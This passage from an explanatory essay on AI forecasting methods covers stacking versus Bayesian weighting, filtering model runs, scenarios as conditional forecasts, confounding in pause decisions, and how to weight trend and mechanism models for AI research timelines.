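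### When every model on the list is wrong

The example assumed that one of the three models is right. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), weighting models by their probability is the best method when the list includes the true model and the starting weights are right. Statisticians use "M-open" for cases where they know that the true model is missing from the list and can't write it down. AI forecasting is such a case, because no simple equation describes AI companies, chip factories and governments.

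Bayes' rule can then produce too much confidence. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), which studies models written by an AI, warns that the weight can concentrate on a single wrong model. In the worked example, one observation raised the loop's weight to 0.85. A second observation with the same probabilities would raise it to 0.98, even if both came from the same company's benchmarks and were hardly separate evidence.

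Stacking is an alternative to weighting models by Bayes' rule. It chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate on data the models were not fitted to. Suppose two models each forecast 100 events. The first gave the actual result a probability of 80% in 60 cases and 20% in the remaining 40, while the second gave it 20% in those 60 cases and 80% in those 40. Bayes' rule favors the first model by about a trillion to one and in effect discards the second. Stacking gives the first model a weight of two thirds. The combined forecast then gives the actual results a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 51%, compared with 46% for the first model alone.

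Stacking needs a long record of settled forecasts, which no model of AI research has yet, but forecasters can add rival explanations to the list. The trend, loop and slowdown models leave out nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI. Suppose a catch-up model starts with a weight of 0.10, taken proportionally from the others, and assigns a probability of 40% to the acceleration and 30% to the claim. After updating on the acceleration, the loop's weight is 0.67 instead of 0.85, and the forecast for the claim is 50% instead of 55%. Part of the loop's earlier lead existed only because the forecaster had left out another model that also predicted the acceleration.

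Two models can also both be partly right. A comment on Muehlhauser's post summarized research by Monteith and colleagues (2011), who found that ordinary Bayesian averaging did worse than cruder methods because it assumes that only one model is correct. When they applied it to combinations of models, it did better than those methods. Similarly, progress at Anthropic may have sped up both because AI helped with research and because the company expanded reinforcement learning, so a forecaster should include a model with both causes.

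### Keeping only the runs that match

The AI Futures Project used the same logic in November 2026. Each run of its model uses its own values for the uncertain quantities, so it acts as a separate small model. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 that month and discarded the others, which in Bayesian terms gives those runs a weight of zero.

In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Everyone in the group now thought it likely in 2027, and METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The filtered runs gave earlier dates than a simple extension of recent progress, partly because AI in those runs usually started with better research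 judgment and partly because the full model includes the effect of further automation.

Filtering is a sound way to bring a model into line with new data, and it is better than adjusting the dates by feel. But it compares the model's runs only with one another and not with a rival model, so it doesn't penalize the model for giving the observation a low probability. When that probability was low, the forecast rests on the few extreme runs that match the observation.

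Filtering also can't correct a link that doesn't affect the observed data. If a model draws the strengths of two links independently and the data depend only on the first, filtering leaves the second as uncertain as before. Tadepalli makes this objection about the step from automated AI research to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People who expect that step to be slow usually point to shortages of data from outside AI research, and METR's report contains no evidence about those shortages.

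ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much one such assumption can matter. His model, derived from the AI Futures Project's, separates two kinds of research judgment. One is predicting which small experiments will also work at large scale, which developers can check fairly easily. The other is knowing whether a better score means a more useful system, which is much harder to check. If both kinds improve equally fast, AI that surpasses top experts arrives in June 2027. If the second improves a sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029. Nobody has measured either rate.

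Filtering also doesn't show whether the forecasters have interpreted the observation correctly. The 1.7 comes from METR's guess at AI's share of a speedup whose size is uncertain, but filtering uses it as if it were a measurement. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of that computing power when they become more productive. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculates that experiment compute growing at twice its usual rate would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast, that leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything else, including AI's help.

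Changes to a model's structure can matter more than new data. The revision described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed back the forecast date for full automation of coding by about three to five years. The new data and estimates in the AI Futures Project's April update moved Kokotajlo's median by about a year and a half. A group that publishes a filtered forecast should therefore also publish the results for at least one other model structure.

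### Scenarios as conditional forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't believe a scenario will happen can read it as a forecast of what follows if some condition holds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. A reader who gives full automation of coding by early 2027 only a 20% chance can still ask what would happen over the following year if it came. The answer may remain useful if automation comes in 2029 instead.

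Forecasters can also measure actual progress against a scenario that gives dates and numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and used this as an additional way to forecast. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, it would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, their preliminary figure for July, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Before counting AI's help, they expected slower progress than this, because growth in computing power and staff should slow. The method also assumes that the pace of progress before the takeoff predicts the pace of the takeoff itself.

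#### What a condition carries with it

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy would help them win, even if their policies would do no harm.

The same problem arises with AI policy. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident next year, and governments would pause AI development with 50% probability after an incident and 5% without one. Without a pause, the chance of a later disaster is 10% if there was an incident and 2% if there wasn't. A pause halves the chance in either case. Overall, the chance of a disaster is about 3.9% if governments pause and 2.9% if they don't. Pausing looks harmful even though it halves the risk in both cases, because governments mostly pause after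 incidents, when the risk is already higher.

A forecaster can avoid this by making a separate forecast for each combination of the other important variables, then comparing cases that differ only in the pause. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people, but Alexander notes that AI forecasters could work through them at modest cost. AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, though they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Researchers can't rerun the real world this way, so errors in causal forecasts about AI will remain hard to detect.

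#### Finding the crux

Two people can also use a scenario to find where they disagree, by each estimating the chance of every step given the earlier ones. Suppose one person gives 90% to AI writing nearly all of a company's code by a certain date, 70% to this tripling the speed of research, and 60% to the speedup continuing without more chips. The other gives 85%, 20% and 50%. Their overall estimates are 38% and 8.5%, a ratio of about 4.4, and the tripling step alone accounts for a factor of 3.5. They should therefore look for evidence on how much automated coding speeds up research instead of arguing about whether AI will write the code. The skeptics in the 2023 debate already expected very capable AI, so the same exercise with them would probably have traced the disagreement to steps long after the research loop.

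Scenarios can also test plans. The AI Futures Project counted it against a plan if it works only when a major government or company acts strongly against its own incentives. A critic replied that leaders often act on whim, and the project agreed that such a plan could still be reasonable if its author argued openly for the unusual behavior. Another reader pointed out that every concrete scenario makes an assumption about who has the power to decide. Someone proposing to "pause if AI becomes dangerous" can leave this out, but someone writing a scenario of the pause has to specify who orders it and who obeys.

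### When each deserves more weight

How much weight a forecaster gives the trend should depend most on how far ahead the forecast looks. Doubling times of 3.6 and four months lead to time horizons that differ by only 12% after six months but by a factor of two after three years. Hardly any mechanism can change the trend within a few months, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to depart from it over that period, such as a company stopping a training run. The trend also deserves more weight when it rests on many measurements and when its inputs are growing as they did before. Its slope is usually more reliable than its level, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found for time horizons.

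The trend deserves less weight when the forecast concerns tasks other than the ones measured. Greenblatt reports in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had expected horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but found they were about 20 times as long. He thought horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, while Naam puts the gap at more than thirtyfold. Forecasters can't tell from METR's curve which of them is right. They need data from the other tasks, or an account of what makes a task hard for AI.

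Mechanisms deserve more weight when an input is about to change, as when Kwa expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030, but the causal link must also have passed some test. Tadepalli proposes a test for the claim that AI makes Anthropic's researchers many times faster. He calculates that if each researcher worked seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's computing power to keep current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli thinks this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

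The comparison leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Anthropic's researchers may gain more than OpenAI's. But the gap between 1.3 and the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported is too large to ignore. Until someone measures the speedup directly, forecasters should give the loop less weight than those reports suggest.

Since these considerations change with the forecast horizon, the weights should too. A forecaster might give the trend a weight of 0.8 for a date six months away and 0.4 for the state of AI research in 2030, and divide the rest among the loop, a slowdown and explanations that nobody has yet proposed.
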